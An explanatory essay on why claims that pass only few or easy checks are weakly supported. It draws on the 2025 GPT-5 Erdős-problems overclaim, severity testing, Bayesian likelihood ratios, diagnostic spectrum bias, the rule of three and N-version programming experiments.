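# Claims that pass only a few or easy checks: why they mislead, and how coverage requirements guard against them

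## What makes a passed check weak support for a claim?

People accept most claims because someone else has checked them, as when a referee reads a proof or an engineer runs tests. But a claim can pass every check and still have very little support if there were few checks, if they were so easy that a wrong claim would also have passed, or if none of them tested the claim's weak point. This problem occurs in the philosophy of science, statistics, medicine, software testing and the evaluation of AI systems. One common remedy is a coverage requirement, a rule that a claim doesn't pass until someone has run a stated set or share of the checks.

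An announcement by OpenAI staff in October 2025 is a small example of the problem. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website, Erdős Problems, which collects the questions that Paul Erdős left behind and marks each one as open or solved. On 11 or 12 October (accounts differ), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI posted that GPT-5 Pro, a version of the company's newest language model, had "solved" problem 339 by finding that somebody had solved it twenty years earlier. The mathematician Mark Sellke followed with ten problems "listed as open" for which the model had located answers. Then Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", and that all of them had been open for decades. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) sets out this order of events. The error entered with Weil's post,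 which changed "listed as open" to "unsolved".

A fair amount of checking went into the answers themselves. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025) report that the team gave the model a link to each open problem, or a screenshot of it, and told it to search the internet for a solution. The references it returned were generally accurate and easy to verify by hand, and the team saw no case in which it pretended to have found a correct one. For problem 1043, the solution was in a side comment in a 1961 paper that relied on an earlier paper in German, and GPT-5 translated the proofs so that the mathematicians could verify them. These checks showed that the papers existed and that their proofs were correct and answered the questions, but Weil's claim also required checking whether anyone had already solved the problems. The search results showed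 that someone had, since all ten solutions came from published work.

Bloom publicly supplied the missing check. He called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that GPT-5 had found references he did not know about; "open" on his site meant only that he had not seen a paper with a solution. Weil deleted the post. Bubeck first said that people had misunderstood him, which the critic Gary Marcus openly disbelieved in *Erdosgate*. In a longer message, quoted in an update to Marcus's post, Bubeck wrote that his first remark had been tongue-in-cheek and that what had excited him was searching the literature. The Decoder faulted the wording, saying that Bubeck knew what the model had contributed and still used the ambiguous phrase "found solutions".

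Some of the reaction also went too far. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and presented them as its own. That does not fit the account by Bubeck and colleagues, in which the prompts asked for references and the model gave them. For problem 750, the model also added a short deduction that was not in the paper it had found.

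The checks on the references could not have supported the word "unsolved". Mathematicians had worked out and published the proofs long before, which is why the claim passed the checks on correctness and would fail a check on novelty.

### The terms

A claim is a statement that could be wrong. A check, which some writers call a "test" or "probe", is any procedure that could show the claim to be wrong. A claim passes a check if the check runs and exposes no error, and fails if it exposes one. The verdict on the claim as a whole can also be "undetermined", if people have examined too little to decide.

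People often leave out that third verdict, as Weil did in his post. Bubeck and colleagues write that, in practice, "open" in Bloom's database means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and did not find one. Problem pages on Erdős Problems carry a similar disclaimer, with advice to search the literature before spending much effort on a problem. Weil's wording treated an unfinished search as a finding that no solution existed.

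Coverage is the share of the checks or cases a claim calls for that someone actually examined. Weil's claim called for at least four checks: that the cited papers exist, that their proofs are right, that they answer the question Erdős asked, and that nobody had answered it before. Coverage was three of these four. Engineers who prove properties of software use the word more strictly. Tomb and Joshi (2025), in *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, call a part of a system uncovered if an engineer could replace it with anything at all and the verification would still succeed. By that standard, running a check over a piece of code covers it only if the check can fail when the code is wrong.

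Two more terms, "thin pass" and "selective weakness", are descriptive labels, not established technical terms. A claim gets a thin pass when the checks it passes are too few or too easy to separate a true claim from a false one. A selective weakness is a failure confined to particular kinds of case, so it stays hidden unless someone checks those cases. The closest established ideas are the weak test and the vacuous pass. A weak test is one that a false claim would probably have passed too, so a claim that passes it gets only a thin pass.

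The idea of a vacuous pass comes from model checking, in which a program checks whether the possible behaviours of a hardware or software design satisfy a stated property. *How Vacuous is Vacuous?* gives the example of the property "a request is followed by an acknowledgment", which may hold simply because the system never generated a request. Such a pass is vacuous because there was no relevant case to examine. If the part of the design that sends acknowledgments is broken, the fault appears only when somebody makes a request, so a run without requests will pass every time.

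### Three defects behind one clean record

A claim can pass every check because there were too few checks, because the checks were too easy, or because none of them tested the claim where it is weak. The Erdős problems provide an example of each.

Problem 339 shows what happens with too few checks. It comes from a hundred-page paper by Erdős and Ronald Graham that lists many other problems and has roughly 700 citations. A mathematician who follows some of those citations and finds no solution has run a sensible check but stopped too early. Checking more of them would eventually have led to the solution, but it would have taken a person a very long time. Bubeck and colleagues report that GPT-5 Pro found it on the first query.

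The claim that Erdős problem 515 was still open could too easily pass the usual check, a keyword search for a solution. The problem asks whether a path exists along which certain integrals stay finite. The paper that settles it proves a more general theorem in different vocabulary and mentions neither Erdős nor his problem, so a keyword search would probably have found nothing whether or not a solution existed. Repeating the search with the same keywords adds almost no support for the claim.

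Software engineers find such checks by planting a small fault in a program, which makes the altered program a "mutant", and rerunning the tests. If every test still passes, the tests cannot detect that fault. Groce, McKenney and Holmes describe a surviving mutant as a weakness in the falsifiability of a "scientific theory" of how the program behaves. They draw on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a theory gains its standing from being exposed to refutation. Severity measures this exposure as the probability that a test would have revealed an error if there had been one.

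A claim can also pass many strict checks that all miss its weak point. In *What Would Make This Fail?*, Brown describes a program he wrote to check the style of his documents. It printed CLEAN for a document that contained an arithmetic error of a few thousand dollars. The program had worked correctly, since it was only meant to check style, and Brown points out that a second and a third style checker would also have returned CLEAN. A different kind of reviewer found the error by reading the same text.

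The best figures on this defect come from a Google DeepMind project. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran an AI research agent called Aletheia on the 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's database still marked as open in December 2025. The agent's own verifier narrowed the output, and human mathematicians then gave a definite grade to 200 candidate solutions. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. But 50 of those 63 solved a problem that Erdős had not meant, often a trivial one, because the statement was faulty or the agent had misread it. The literature already contained solutions to eight of the remaining 13 problems.

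Further proof-reading would not have reduced 63 to 13, because the proofs contained no errors. Feng and colleagues say that formal verification, in which a computer checks every step of a proof, cannot help with these difficulties either. Their last step, checking whether each solution was already in the literature and whether it addressed the intended problem, was the longest and most arduous. Their count of new autonomous solutions was as high as nine before that step and five after it. They call even the final classification an upper bound on novelty.

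The same missing check has affected other work on open problems. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of unsolved research questions, dropped one problem on a second review because its answer was already in the literature. The design of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős*, a test of AI systems on open problems, depends on this check. It uses open problems because the literature holds no complete solution for a model to reproduce. If a problem on the list has a forgotten solution, a model may get credit for remembering it.

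### A fragile claim may still be true

A claim that has passed only a few or easy checks has weak support, but it may still be true. *An Efficiently Checkable, Proof-Based Formulation of Vacuity in Model Checking* (2004) treats a vacuous pass as a problem with the justification for calling a property true. For example, a design that has never received a request vacuously passes a check that every request is acknowledged, but it may still acknowledge requests correctly. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, likewise describes claims that go beyond the current evidence as "not established" by it, which is different from being false.

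Bubeck and colleagues include a cautionary tale about an AI-generated proof. The computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that they had been curious about for years. After several bad arguments, one of which cited an online discussion that had never taken place, the model produced an elegant and correct proof of a lower bound. The two then found a construction that matched the bound exactly, and they believed they had a new result. They soon learned that a short paper by Noga Alon, online for nearly three years, contained the same bound and proved the lower bound in the same way as the model.

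Aletheia's solution to problem 1051 also began as a correct proof of unknown novelty. Feng and colleagues searched for an earlier solution and found none, and a collaboration between mathematicians and AI systems extended the result into a research paper. While only correctness had been checked, the claim "this is new" had equally weak support in both cases. It was false for the code problem and, as far as the team could tell, true for problem 1051.

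The broader claim that AI systems can solve open Erdős problems has held up better than Weil's post. By 30 June 2026, a community register listed 57 problems on which AI had worked without significant human involvement and no comparable literature had been identified, and 24 for which comparable literature was found afterwards. *From Solvers to Research* warns that the register mixes full, partial, incorrect and unverified results, so 57 is not a count of confirmed solutions. Still, the October failure alone doesn't show that all such claims are empty.

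The label "No comparable literature identified" is also a passed check, and its value depends on how hard people looked. Bloom and the mathematician Terence Tao have posted searches in which language models failed to find a solution. Bubeck and colleagues call such a search a "soft certificate" that the published literature probably does not contain one. A posted search is better than the label alone because readers can see what somebody tried.

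### An example with ten checks

An invented example can show how strongly a thin record of checks supports a claim. The claim calls for ten checks, six easy and four hard, and people reading the record don't know whether the claim is sound.

| Kind of check | Number | Chance that a sound claim passes each | Chance that an unsound claim passes each | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 6 | 0.99 | 0.90 | All six passed |
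| Hard | 4 | 0.95 | 0.20 | None run |

A sound claim can fail a check by bad luck, slightly more often on hard checks than on easy ones. An unsound claim passes a given easy check nine times in ten but a given hard one only once in five. The unsound claim's weakness is selective, showing mainly in the cases that the hard checks examine. In the Erdős announcement, the easy checks correspond to reading a published proof and confirming that it works, and the hard ones to finding out whether anyone had already solved the problem.

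The record contains six passes and no failure. A score that counts only the checks that ran would be perfect, although coverage is six out of ten. The record doesn't show why the four hard checks are missing. Perhaps they cost too much, time ran out, or someone avoided them because they expected a bad result. An unsound claim could also have produced this record, though somewhat less often than a sound one.

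## How much does passing an easy check tell you?

Passing an easy check is weak evidence that a claim is sound, because a sound claim is only slightly more likely to pass than an unsound one. In the ten-check example, someone who starts out thinking the claim has a 50% chance of being sound should raise that to about 64% after the six easy passes. A single pass on a hard check, without any easy ones, would raise it to about 83%. Philosophers and statisticians have long disagreed about whether this calculation captures everything that matters about a check.

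### Predictions that might have failed

Karl Popper became interested in this problem because some theories seemed to pass every check. Popper (1957), in *Science*, recalls telling the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919 about a child who did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler easily explained the case without having seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience", and Popper replied that with this case his experience was presumably thousand-and-one-fold.

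Popper suspected that the earlier thousand cases were no sounder than this one, because Adler's theory could fit any behaviour. It could explain both a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who gives his life trying to save the child, since a feeling of inferiority might drive either man to prove that he dared to do it. If a theory fits every possible case, finding a case that fits is equally likely whether the theory is true or false, so even a thousand such cases are no evidence for it.

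Einstein's theory of gravitation was different because it ruled out some possible observations. It implied that stars close to the sun, which astronomers could photograph only during an eclipse, would appear slightly displaced. Popper thought the theory would have been refuted if Arthur Eddington's 1919 expedition had clearly found no displacement. He concluded that a confirmation should count only if it comes from a risky prediction, meaning one we would have expected to fail if we had never heard of the theory. Soothsayers avoid this risk by making predictions so vague that they can hardly fail.

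The eclipse also shows that the difficulty of a check depends on the exact question. Popper admits in a footnote that classical physics could account for about half of Einstein's effect, so a check on whether starlight bends at all would have been fairly easy to pass. The hard check was on the amount of bending, and the 1919 photographs were weaker evidence of that than Popper's account suggests. The philosopher Deborah Mayo writes in *Severe Testing*, a 2025 article discussed below, that nobody had a stringent estimate until radio astronomers used quasars in the 1960s.

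Popper also denied that evidence can support a theory inductively. As the philosopher John Norton explains, calling a theory "corroborated" in Popper's sense means only that it has survived severe testing. Popper's account therefore can't be used to work out how much more confident to be in a theory after it passes a test.

Paul Meehl applied the preference for risky predictions to his own field, psychology. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, retell his best-known example. One theory predicts that it will rain in Turin on three days next month, and another predicts rain on the third, fourth and seventh. A 30-day month has about 1.07 billion possible patterns of wet and dry days. Of these, 4,060 have exactly three wet days, and only one has rain on just the three days the second theory names. Most people would be more impressed if the second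 theory turned out right, because it had many more ways to be wrong.

In *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, Meehl (1967) argues that psychologists mostly make the vaguer kind of prediction, and that better experiments make those predictions easier to pass. A theory in physics usually predicts a number, so a more precise instrument narrows the range of results that agree with it. A theory in psychology usually predicts only that one group will score higher than another. Hardly any two groups are exactly equal on anything, so a large enough study will nearly always find a statistically significant difference in one direction or the other. A worthless theory then has about an even chance of having predicted the right direction.

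He supported this with data he was analysing with David Lykken, which covered more than 55,000 Minnesota high-school seniors and 45 variables, including birth order, religious preference and interest in woodworking. They found a statistically significant relationship in 91% of the pairs of variables. If a false theory passes half the time, a pass can be at most twice as probable for a true theory as for a false one, however many students take part.

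In *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, Meehl (1978) complained that theories in "soft" psychology tend to be neither refuted nor corroborated, and fade away as people lose interest. He partly blamed excessive reliance on significance tests. In *Appraising and Amending Theories*, Meehl (1990) argued that a theory that fails a test is worth repairing, rather than dropping at once, if it has already made precise and unexpected predictions that came true, because such successes would be "damn strange coincidences" if the theory had no truth to it.

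### Bad evidence, no test

Popper never gave severity an exact definition. The most developed modern account is Mayo's. In her 2018 book, *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, she gives its weakest form, which is that we have no evidence for a claim if nobody has done anything to rule out the ways it may be false. She calls a result "bad evidence, no test" if the method was practically guaranteed to find agreement with the claim and had little or no ability to find flaws in it.

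Her example is a set of clinical trials at Duke University between 2007 and 2010, which more than 100 patients signed up for. Anil Potti and Joseph Nevins had built a model meant to predict which chemotherapy would work for a given patient. The usual way to check such a model is to hold back part of the data and see how well the model predicts it. But a student had warned that the developers were keeping only the samples that fitted the model best and had removed over half of the originals. When Baggerly and Coombes, at another cancer centre, kept the two sets of data properly apart, the model did no better than chance. Potti dismissed their result because they had not used his method, but that method had almost no chance of showing that the model was unreliable.

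Mayo's full severity requirement has two conditions, which she labels S-1 and S-2:

- S-1: the data agree with the claim, so the claim passes.
- S-2: if the claim were false, it would very probably not have passed so well.

An easy check can satisfy S-1 as well as a hard one does. It falls short on S-2.

Severity depends on the specific claim, method and result, so the same data can test one claim well and another badly. Mayo gives the example of a plant whose cooling system may be leaking. Engineers take 100 temperature readings of the water it discharges and get a mean of 152 degrees Fahrenheit, with a standard error of 1 degree. The claim that the true mean is above 150 passes with a severity of about 0.98, because if the true mean were 150 or lower, at least about 98% of such samples would have had a lower mean. The severity is 0.84 for the claim that the true mean is above 151, but only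 0.16 for the claim that it is above 153, so the data do not warrant that last claim.

None of these figures is the probability that the claim is true. Mayo distinguishes how probable a claim is from how well it has been tested. Her example is the Higgs particle, which people thought probable, if not certain, well before physicists had tested for it properly in about 2012. A claim can be believable for background reasons and still have passed only easy checks. Keeping this distinction in mind when reading a record of passes helps readers avoid giving a plausible claim credit for passing checks that tested it very little.

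### The ten checks worked through

Bayesian statisticians do want the probability that the claim is true, and they get it by updating an earlier one. They work in odds, the probability that the claim is sound divided by the probability that it isn't:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The prior odds are the odds before the check, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the claim is sound, divided by its probability if the claim is unsound.

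With the pass rates in the invented example, one easy pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1. The ratios multiply if the checks are independent, meaning that for a claim of either kind, the result of one check does not change the chance of passing the next. Six easy passes then have a combined ratio of 1.1⁶, or about 1.8, while a single hard pass has a ratio of 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75.

| Record | Probability if sound | Probability if unsound | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
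|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six easy passes | 0.94 | 0.53 | 1.8 | 64% | 16% |
| One hard pass | 0.95 | 0.20 | 4.75 | 83% | 35% |

More than half of all unsound claims would pass all six easy checks. On the scale that van Dongen and colleagues reproduce from earlier Bayesian work, a ratio between 1 and 3 is only "anecdotal" evidence, and one between 3 and 10 is "moderate". So even the hard pass is far from conclusive, and someone who initially gave the claim a 10% chance of being sound should still think it more likely unsound than sound.

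The example favors the easy checks by assuming they are independent. If all six looked for the same fault in the same way, passing them all would be little more informative than passing one, which raises a 50% probability only to 52%.

Failing a hard check is much more informative than passing one. An unsound claim fails a hard check 80% of the time and a sound claim 5% of the time, so one failure would lower the probability that a claim is sound from 50% to about 6%. People who leave out the hard checks lose the chance of strong evidence for or against the claim.

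### Do only the results count?

The calculation uses only the probability of what actually happened. Many Bayesians think this is right, as do likelihoodists, who measure evidence by likelihood ratios and leave out prior odds. Both accept the likelihood principle, which holds that the likelihoods contain all the evidence that the observed data provide about the competing hypotheses. Mayo quotes the statistician Leonard Savage, who called the likelihoods "the entire evidence of the experiment".

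Suppose two engineers, Anna and Ben, each test a device twelve times and see it fail three times. Anna had planned to run twelve trials, while Ben had planned to keep going until the third failure, which came on the twelfth trial. If the device's true failure rate is *f*, the probability of Anna's result is 220*f*³(1 − *f*)⁹ and the probability of Ben's is 55*f*³(1 − *f*)⁹. The constants 220 and 55 don't depend on *f*, so they cancel out of any likelihood ratio between two values of *f*, and by the likelihood principle Anna and Ben have the same evidence about *f*.

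But if the device fails half the time, the probability that it would do this well or better is 7.3% under Anna's plan and 3.3% under Ben's. With the customary cut-off of 5%, Ben can reject the claim that it fails half the time, but Anna can't. Critics of significance tests find this absurd, since both of them saw the device do the same thing. Mayo thinks the difference is real, because the two plans had different chances of misleading the person who followed them.

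Her argument is stronger when the plan is designed to produce a particular answer. Suppose a researcher tests whether an effect is exactly zero and keeps collecting data until the result is statistically significant at the 5% level. Savage and his co-authors themselves pointed out that this researcher will, with probability 1, eventually reject the hypothesis of no effect even if it is true. The Bayesian evaluation of the final data does not depend on this stopping rule. The mathematical psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers has written that a mathematical analysis contradicts the feeling that stopping this way is cheating. Mayo answers that his analysis assumes a measure of evidence that obeys the likelihood principle.

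Bayesians do have some protection. If someone fixes two exact hypotheses in advance and one of them must be true, the chance of getting a likelihood ratio of at least *c* in favour of the false one is at most 1/*c*. The ten-check example meets those conditions, so an unsound claim can get a ratio of 4.75 in its favour at most 21% of the time. It gets one whenever it passes the hard check, which happens 20% of the time. Mayo accepts the bound but objects that real research rarely meets these conditions. Researchers usually face many possible hypotheses, and sometimes choose one after seeing the data.

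Her other main objection is that a claim can beat a weak competitor without facing a proper check. Seeing one white swan refutes "all swans are black", so the likelihood ratio favouring "90% of swans are white" over that claim is infinite. But the sighting does little to rule out other ways the 90% claim could be false, such as only 30% of swans being white.

The same worry applies to the hard check in the table. The figure of 0.20 applies only to unsound claims with the weakness that the check looks for. Suppose half of the unsound claims have a different flaw, which the check can't detect, and these pass 95% of the time. Unsound claims then pass 57.5% of the time on average, the likelihood ratio drops from 4.75 to about 1.65, and passing raises a claim that started at even odds to only a 62% probability of being sound. That makes passing the hard check slightly weaker evidence than passing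 the six easy ones. A Bayesian can account for the other flaw, but only after thinking of it.

Van Dongen and colleagues agree with Popper and Mayo that severity matters, and they treat it as a property of the choice of hypotheses and the design of the experiment. In their example, patients receive either therapy alone or therapy with a drug. The vague hypothesis is that therapy alone succeeds less than half the time and the combination succeeds more than half the time. The specific hypothesis is that the success rates are 20–30% and 70–80%, respectively. They compare each hypothesis with a model that allows any pair of rates, using data that fit both hypotheses perfectly.

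| Hypothesis | 4 patients per treatment | 20 patients per treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 2.64 | 3.89 |
| Specific | 4.37 | 16.53 |

The figures are likelihood ratios in favour of each hypothesis. Eight patients provide more support for the specific hypothesis than forty do for the vague one. The vague hypothesis covers a quarter of all possible pairs of rates, so its ratio can never go above 4, however many patients the researchers treat. The specific one covers 1%, so its ratio could in principle reach 100, but it drops sharply if the data fall outside that narrow range. This is Meehl's complaint about psychology in Bayesian form, since the success of a low-risk prediction can provide only limited support.

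They also ask researchers to work out beforehand how often an experiment would mislead them. In one design, with 36 people in each of two groups and a moderate true effect, the evidence would point the wrong way 9.6% of the time and be inconclusive 55.1% of the time. With 190 people per group, both figures fall to 1% or less. But they accept that once the data have been collected, the Bayesian evaluation is the same whether or not the test was severe.

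Mayo's 2025 reply, in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, focuses on that concession. Van Dongen and colleagues offer a Bayesian version of her principle, in which we have evidence for a claim if and only if the likelihood ratio is high enough and the chance of misleading evidence was low. Mayo points out that if the likelihoods already contain all the evidence, the second condition can't affect how we assess the evidence after the experiment. I doubt anyone can consistently hold both that the second condition is necessary and that the likelihoods contain all the evidence.

 

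Their own main criticism of Mayo is less convincing. They return to the overheated water and suppose that its normal temperature is 100 degrees, not 150. A mean reading of 152 would then be alarming, yet the severity of the claim "above 153" would still be 0.16. Mayo replies that a reading 50 standard errors above normal would make engineers suspect the thermometer, and that 153 seems well supported only because it is being compared with 100, which fits the data so badly. By the same reasoning, the data would also support 154. Engineers may have every reason to act on a reading of 152, but that doesn't make it evidence that the temperature is above 153.

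Mayo's measure has limits too, as Clark Glymour shows in *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior*. If a mean is exactly 151, the claim that it is above 151 is only just false. The severity of that claim is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the sample size. Researchers who accept claims with a severity above 0.95 will therefore accept this false one 5% of the time. To bring that rate down to zero, they have to keep raising the threshold towards 1 as the sample grows.

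The problem is narrower than his statement that severity "does not converge" suggests, because his derivation assumes that the true value lies exactly on the boundary of the claim. If the true mean were 153, the severity of "above 151" would approach 1 as readings accumulated. Ordinary significance tests also have a fixed rate of false alarms unless researchers tighten the cut-off. Still, his result is a useful warning that collecting more data doesn't make the standard for passing stricter.

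Mayo's severity account and the Bayesian account largely agree about easy checks, and they agree exactly when the check is pass-or-fail and chosen in advance. The severity of a pass is the probability that an unsound claim would have failed. The likelihood ratio is the probability that a sound claim passes, divided by one minus the severity. Since no probability is greater than 1, the ratio can't exceed 1 / (1 − severity). An easy check with a severity of 0.10 therefore can't give a ratio above about 1.11. Mayo expects everyone to accept that tests with very low severity give bad evidence, and the Bayesian formula implies the same for these checks.

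However, high severity does not guarantee a high likelihood ratio. A check could be so harsh that sound claims pass it 11% of the time and unsound ones 10%. The severity of a pass is then 0.90, because an unsound claim would very probably have failed, but the likelihood ratio is only 1.1, the same as for an easy check. Mayo leaves open how closely the data must agree with the claim under S-1, so she could require closer agreement there. In practice, a good check has to let sound claims through as well as stop unsound ones.

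### Diagnostic tests tried on easy patients

Medical researchers have measured how easy cases affect evaluations of diagnostic tests. To check the claim that a new test can tell sick people from others, researchers study people whose true condition doctors establish separately. The check is easy if the sick people are very sick and the others are perfectly healthy.

In 1978, David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein asked in the *New England Journal of Medicine* why so many diagnostic tests had proved worthless after seeming promising at first. One reason they gave was that researchers had tried the tests on too narrow a range of people, a problem now known as spectrum bias. Doctors rarely need help telling advanced cancer from good health. The difficult patients are those with early disease or another illness that resembles it. One of their examples was carcinoembryonic antigen, a blood marker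 for bowel cancer that disappointed doctors after promising early results.

Suppose, using invented figures, that in an easy study a test detects 90% of advanced cases and correctly clears 90% of healthy volunteers. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.10 = 9. Among the patients a doctor actually sees, the same test might detect only 80% of cases and clear only 80% of people without the disease, which lowers the ratio to 4. Researchers often combine the two kinds of accuracy in a diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. This ratio is 81 in the easy study and 16 in the clinic, so the easy study exaggerates it about fivefold.

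In 1999, Jeroen Lijmer and colleagues looked for this exaggeration in published research. They took 218 evaluations of diagnostic tests, reported in 184 studies, from existing meta-analyses and used a regression model to compare studies of the same test that differed in design. Studies that recruited patients known to have the disease and a separate control group reported diagnostic odds ratios 3.0 times as high as those from studies of an ordinary clinical population (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). For a test equally accurate on sick and healthy people, a threefold exaggeration would make a true accuracy of 84% look like 90%.

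The threefold figure from 1999 covers studies with separate control groups, but not all of those groups consist of healthy people. In 2006, Anne Rutjes and colleagues looked separately at the easiest comparisons, as part of a larger analysis of 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses. Studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls gave the highest estimates, with diagnostic odds ratios 4.9 times as high. But the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3, so such studies may not exaggerate at all, or may exaggerate far more than fivefold. Both analyses also compare studies that different teams ran in different places, so other differences between the studies may explain some of the gap. The 1999 figure is the firmer of the two, although it measures the broader design.

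## How many passed checks are enough?

At the usual 95% confidence level, about 30 passes are enough to rule out an error that affects one case in ten, but ruling out one that affects one case in a thousand takes about 3,000. These figures hold only if the cases are a random sample and the checks don't all miss the same errors. Otherwise, a claim can pass any number of checks and still have weak support.

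### The chance of missing an error

Suppose a company says that its program calculates every customer's bill correctly, but in fact a share *p* of the bills are wrong. An auditor who recalculates one randomly drawn bill will miss the error with probability 1 − *p*. If the auditor draws *k* bills independently, the chance that all of them look fine is:

**(1 − *p*)ᵏ**

When 10% of the bills are wrong, checking five bills finds no wrong ones 59% of the time, and checking twenty finds none 12% of the time.

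| Share of cases with the error | Chance that 5 checks miss it | Chance that 20 checks miss it | Chance that 100 checks miss it | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 24% | 0.3% | Almost zero | 11 |
| 10% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 2,995 |

An error that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many checks to find. The table also assumes that every check of a bad case exposes the error. If the auditor notices only half of the wrong bills, the effective share drops from 10% to 5%, and twenty checks miss the problem 36% of the time.

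### The rule of three

In practice, the auditor doesn't know *p* and has only a record of *n* checks without a failure. To estimate how common the error could be, the auditor can find the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance, so that (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This is the rule of three, and 3/*n* is a 95% upper bound on the error rate.

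James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand brought the rule to doctors in a 1983 article titled *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember it when they read about an operation with no complications. They recommended using it when there are more than 30 patients. For 30 patients with no complications, the rule gives an upper 95% confidence limit of 10% for the complication rate, close to the exact limit of 9.5%.

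*Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* describes a hospital that starts putting low-risk patients with suspected heart attacks in beds without heart monitors. After six months, none of the 100 patients has had a cardiac arrest. By the rule of three, the risk could still be as high as 3%.

The bound means that if the risk were above 3%, fewer than 5% of hospitals in this position would have such a clean record. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the risk is below 3%, because that would depend on how likely the various risks were to begin with. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* objects to using the upper bound as a cautious estimate, because it can backfire in later calculations, and recommends a Bayesian analysis that uses what doctors already know. Priors meant to be neutral are not a safe substitute for that knowledge, because they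 give different bounds. After 100 passes, the 95% bound is 2.9% under a prior that treats every rate as equally likely, but 1.9% under the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice.

### A limit that more passes can't raise

The detection formula multiplies probabilities, so it works only if each check has an independent chance of finding the error. Suppose a false claim has probability *b* of having a flaw that none of the checks can detect. A claim with that flaw passes every check, so the probability that a false claim passes them all never falls below *b*. A true claim passes them all with probability at most 1, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the claim can't exceed 1/*b*, however many checks it passes.

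The next table shows this limit when 10% of false claims fall in a blind spot. Each check has a 10% chance of exposing any other false claim, and true claims always pass.

| Passes | Likelihood ratio without a blind spot | Likelihood ratio with the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 8.2 | 4.8 |
| 50 | 194 | 9.6 |
| 100 | About 37,600 | 10.0 |

With the blind spot, someone who starts at even odds can never get above 91% confidence. The passes look the same in both columns, so counting them won't show which column applies. At that point, a different kind of check is worth more than another of the same kind. If a new check would expose 80% of the claims that the old ones can't, passing it raises the limit from 10 to 50. Running more style checkers on Brown's document would not have raised the limit.

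### Programs that failed on the same inputs

Software engineers have tried to avoid shared blind spots with N-version programming. Several programmers or teams independently write the same program from one specification, and the finished system runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If two versions each fail on one input in a thousand and their failures are independent, both fail on only one input in a million.

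*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether failures are independent. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program first had to pass a different set of 200 random inputs, so that this step would not filter out shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already run on several million.

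Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own observed rate, there would have been only about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give wrong answers in borderline cases because computer arithmetic has limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. In the preliminary analysis, the shared faults involved programs from both universities, so students who had never met made the same mistakes.

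The experiment also illustrates the detection formula. One programmer used the wrong array index, which made the program fail on 1,297 of the million inputs. A fault that rare has a 77% chance of going undetected in 200 random checks.

The computer scientist Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the result. They objected that:

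- the programmers were students doing a class project
- the program was small, and could take as few as 327 lines
- 200 acceptance inputs were too few
- the programmers had not followed the strict development rules that N-version programming requires.

They also cited their own study of six programs, in which they found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 they removed before acceptance.

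In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their critics had also used student programmers and a program that was small by industry standards. Knight and Leveson had kept their own acceptance step short to avoid removing the faults they wanted to study. Their most important point is that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. A NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities did test independence and reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

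The objections about students and small programs limit how far the result extends, and Knight and Leveson accept that it may not hold for other applications. Extra versions still helped in their data, where a majority vote among three programs failed about 18 times less often than a single program. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed more than 600 times less often.

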